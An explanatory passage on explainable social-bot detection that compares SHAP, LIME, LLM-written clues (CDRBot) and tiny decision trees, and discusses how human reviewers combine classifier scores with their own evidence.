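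A program could use the same signal without a person. A rule that reversed the AI's income prediction whenever the AI was wrong about both similar cases would have been right 78 times out of 104, compared with 74 for the participants. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results and might fail on new cases. But a developer should check whether this kind of information can improve the classifier before asking reviewers to interpret it.

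A person reviewing a flagged account could see the two most similar labelled accounts, along with the classifier's verdict on each. These accounts should come from data not used in training, because a random forest tends to classify the accounts it was trained on correctly, which would hide its weaknesses. They would also need reliable labels, not ones supplied by another detector.

### What does the reviewer know that the model doesn't?

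People can improve on a model more easily if they have information that it lacks. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, participants worked from much the same facts as the AI, and only 14 of the 200 who saw its predictions were more accurate than it was. Four of those 14 saw explanations and ten did not, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, one participant in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues rejected a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers who haul private goods earn a lot. The income data gave an occupation but not this detail.

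Bot reviewers often have extra information. They can read posts that BotometerLite ignores, and a platform may show them private records. But they can also recount evidence the classifier has already used. Suppose flags like the current one are correct 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1 that the account is a bot. The reviewer notices that the account has few followers, which is twice as common among bots as among humans. The classifier has already used follower count, so the probability should stay at 80%. A reviewer who counts it again would double the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, which would be right only if the classifier hadn't used it.

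Now suppose she reads a conversation that a human would be four times as likely as a bot to produce. If this evidence is independent of the profile data, it lowers the odds that the account is a bot from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%. A SHAP chart could help her tell the two situations apart by showing which evidence the score already includes. A short note that the classifier doesn't use the posts might be a simpler way to do this.

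### Bot Detective

*Bot Detective*, the public service that explains bot scores and asks users for feedback, may let its developers collect many judgements cheaply. But users usually don't know who runs the accounts they check. If the developers retrained the classifier on this feedback, it could learn people's mistakes, including their tendency to take bots for humans.

*Social Botomics* (Dimitriadis, Georgiou and Vakali, 2021) describes an improved version that uses LIME instead of SHAP and distinguishes spambots, social bots, self-declared bots, political bots and "cyborgs", which mix human and automated activity. No feature was among the 25 most important for all five types, so a general list of signs of a bot could mislead a reviewer about a particular type.

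LIME fits a simple model to random cases around an account, so its explanations can be unstable. They also depend on a setting called the kernel width, which determines how far from the account the cases can be. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a small width brought LIME's predictions closer to the classifier's. But a very small width would explain little beyond that account, so they chose a compromise.

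The new version also includes a chart that shows where an account's value for a feature falls among the bots and humans in the training data. If 30% of the bots and 10% of the humans have similar values, a reviewer can see that such values are three times as common among the bots, which a SHAP bar doesn't show. The chart is useful only if the training data resembles current accounts. The team found that 69,000 of about 170,000 accounts in public datasets were still available, and that those still active belonged mainly to humans.

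Dimitriadis and colleagues tested how accurately their classifiers identified bots and how closely LIME's predictions matched the classifiers' own. The binary classifier was right about 86% of the time, and the version that also identified types of bots about 90%. These tests did not measure the decisions of people who used the software.

### CDRBot and readable clues

CDRBot, a system by Han and colleagues, uses a language model to write clues about an account's profile, post content, interactions with other users, and patterns of activity. It then bases its prediction on these clues. A clue might be that the account mostly shares commercial links without comment, which a reviewer can check by reading its posts. Such a clue is closer to what Fok recommends than a SHAP bar for friends growth rate.

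To create training examples, the team had a larger language model, DeepSeek-R1, write clues for 6,801 accounts and kept the clues that led it to the correct label. They then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for the outcome its clues produced. On TwiBot-20, CDRBot was 89.1% accurate, compared with 86.6% for the best competing method. On the larger TwiBot-22, it was 77.7% accurate, slightly below the 79.0% of a competitor that uses links between accounts.

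Han and colleagues also report a much higher F1 for CDRBot on TwiBot-22, at 73.6% against 56.7% for that competitor, but the two figures don't seem comparable. Both methods should have been tested on the same accounts, yet the competitor's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 29% of them were bots, while CDRBot's imply 44%. The team may have averaged CDRBot's results over bots and humans but calculated the competitor's for bots only.

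Six annotators rated 200 clues of each kind on three-point scales, which the team converted to scores from 0 to 1. The clues scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for whether their content came from the account, and between 0.78 and 0.86 for "faithfulness", which meant being reasonable and fitting the account's true label. The annotators didn't use the clues to review flagged accounts, so the ratings don't show whether clues would improve a reviewer's decisions.

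In research on explanations, "faithful" usually means instead that an explanation accurately describes how a model reached its output. A clue can fit the correct label without doing this. Because CDRBot makes its prediction from the clues, they contain the information used in that last step, but they don't show why the language model mentioned some facts about the account and left out others. SHAP values, by contrast, come directly from the classifier's output but are hard to interpret.

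One way to test a clue would be to remove the fact it cites from the account's data and rerun the whole system. If the verdict didn't change, that fact may not have mattered much, however convincing it sounded. But the verdict might also stay the same because other facts carry the same information.

Han and colleagues give an example of a clue that led CDRBot to predict "bot" for an account labelled "human". According to the clue, the account was a verified one for a television series, was seven years old and had over 2.1 million followers, and its low number of friends was typical of institutional or promotional accounts. A reviewer could confirm all the numbers and still be misled, because an official account can be run by a team of people. Another clue made a bot seem human by describing its slang, jokes and emotional posts.

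The team says that CDRBot should assist human reviewers, not replace them. CDRBot's fluent text could make its mistakes more persuasive, as text explanations may have done in the student dropout study.

### A model small enough to read

A very small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because a reviewer can follow every step from the account to the verdict. Those steps are the model itself, so they are an accurate description of it. Hays, Schutzman and their co-authors trained such trees on the standard Twitter datasets, each reaching a verdict after at most four questions. They also trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one.

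| Dataset | Most questions per account | Tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy | Forest trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 52% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 56% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 58% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 52% |

The tree for TwiBot-20 checks only whether the account is verified. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. One of the trees for cresci-2017 checks whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from research on natural disasters. A reviewer who saw that an account had been flagged for never mentioning earthquakes would immediately know something was wrong. In a SHAP chart for a large model, the same shortcut might be easier to miss because it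 would be one of many bars.

Hays and Schutzman stress that they don't recommend these trees as bot detectors. A tree can be easy to understand and still be useless on other accounts. The forest's relatively good result on cresci-2017 may also reflect accounts or collection methods that the datasets share.

A simpler model can also be less accurate, leaving reviewers more mistakes to correct. On TwiBot-20, the one-question tree makes about five more mistakes per 100 accounts than the best published model, so reviewers using the tree would have to correct about that many to match the model's accuracy. On rtbust-2019, they would have to correct 22 per 100, although the best model there also used the time between retweets, which wasn't available for the tree.

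Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy predicted people's accuracy better than anything else they measured, accounting for about 28% of the variation between participants. This may be partly because some participants got easier cases by chance, which both they and the AI would judge more accurately. Still, the finding suggests that developers shouldn't give up much real accuracy for a model that is easier to read.

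It is unclear how much accuracy a platform would lose by using the small model, because the large models' advantage in these comparisons may come from shortcuts in the datasets. A platform should compare the two models on recent accounts that its own staff have investigated, and then test whether reviewers make better decisions with the small model than with the large model's score alone.
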